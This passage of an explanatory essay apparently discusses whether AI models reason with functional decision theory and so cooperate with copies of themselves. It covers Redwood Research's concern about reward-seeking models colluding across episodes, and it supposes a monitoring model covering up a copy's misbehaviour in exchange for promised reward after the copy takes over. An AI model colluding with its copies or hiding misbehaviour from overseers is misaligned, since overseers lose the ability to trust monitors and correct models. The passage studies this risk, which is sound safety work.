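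But deployed models haven't all learned to reason causally. The researchers who trained Kimi also asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol which decision theory they preferred, and each chose functional decision theory in all 100 of its answers. Under that theory, an agent chooses as though it were setting the output of every copy of its decision procedure, so it cooperates with an exact copy. Kundu and colleagues also cite Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models tended to view evidential decision theory more favourably. What a model says about decision theory may not predict what it does, but these answers weaken the assumption that capable models will reason causally by default.

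Selection between whole models can also undo the pressure towards defection, as it did for Krueger and colleagues' learners. The commenter who expected training to favour defection made an exception for this kind of selection. They were still worried about anthropic uncertainty, where the pressure from training seemed weak or absent.

Redwood Research considers collusion across episodes "a serious concern" for models that seek reward within an episode. A model that cares only about the reward for a single action might collude less, because one action leaves little room to form and carry out a joint plan. But this doesn't reassure Redwood much, because it considers arguments that collusion is difficult very fragile. It is more optimistic about a reward-seeking model that monitors a copy of itself. Reporting the copy's misbehaviour may earn the monitor a reward now, while covering it up risks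 a low score for no immediate gain. The monitor might still cover it up if the copy could persuade it that it would be rewarded after the copy took over.

The experiments so far test simultaneous choices, not a series of instances that each inherit a user from the last. Researchers could test the York chain directly by hiding how demanding the user is and varying who the assistant believes answered the previous request. If it steers when it believes a copy of itself answered, but not when it believes a person did, it is probably treating its own choice as evidence of what its predecessor chose.
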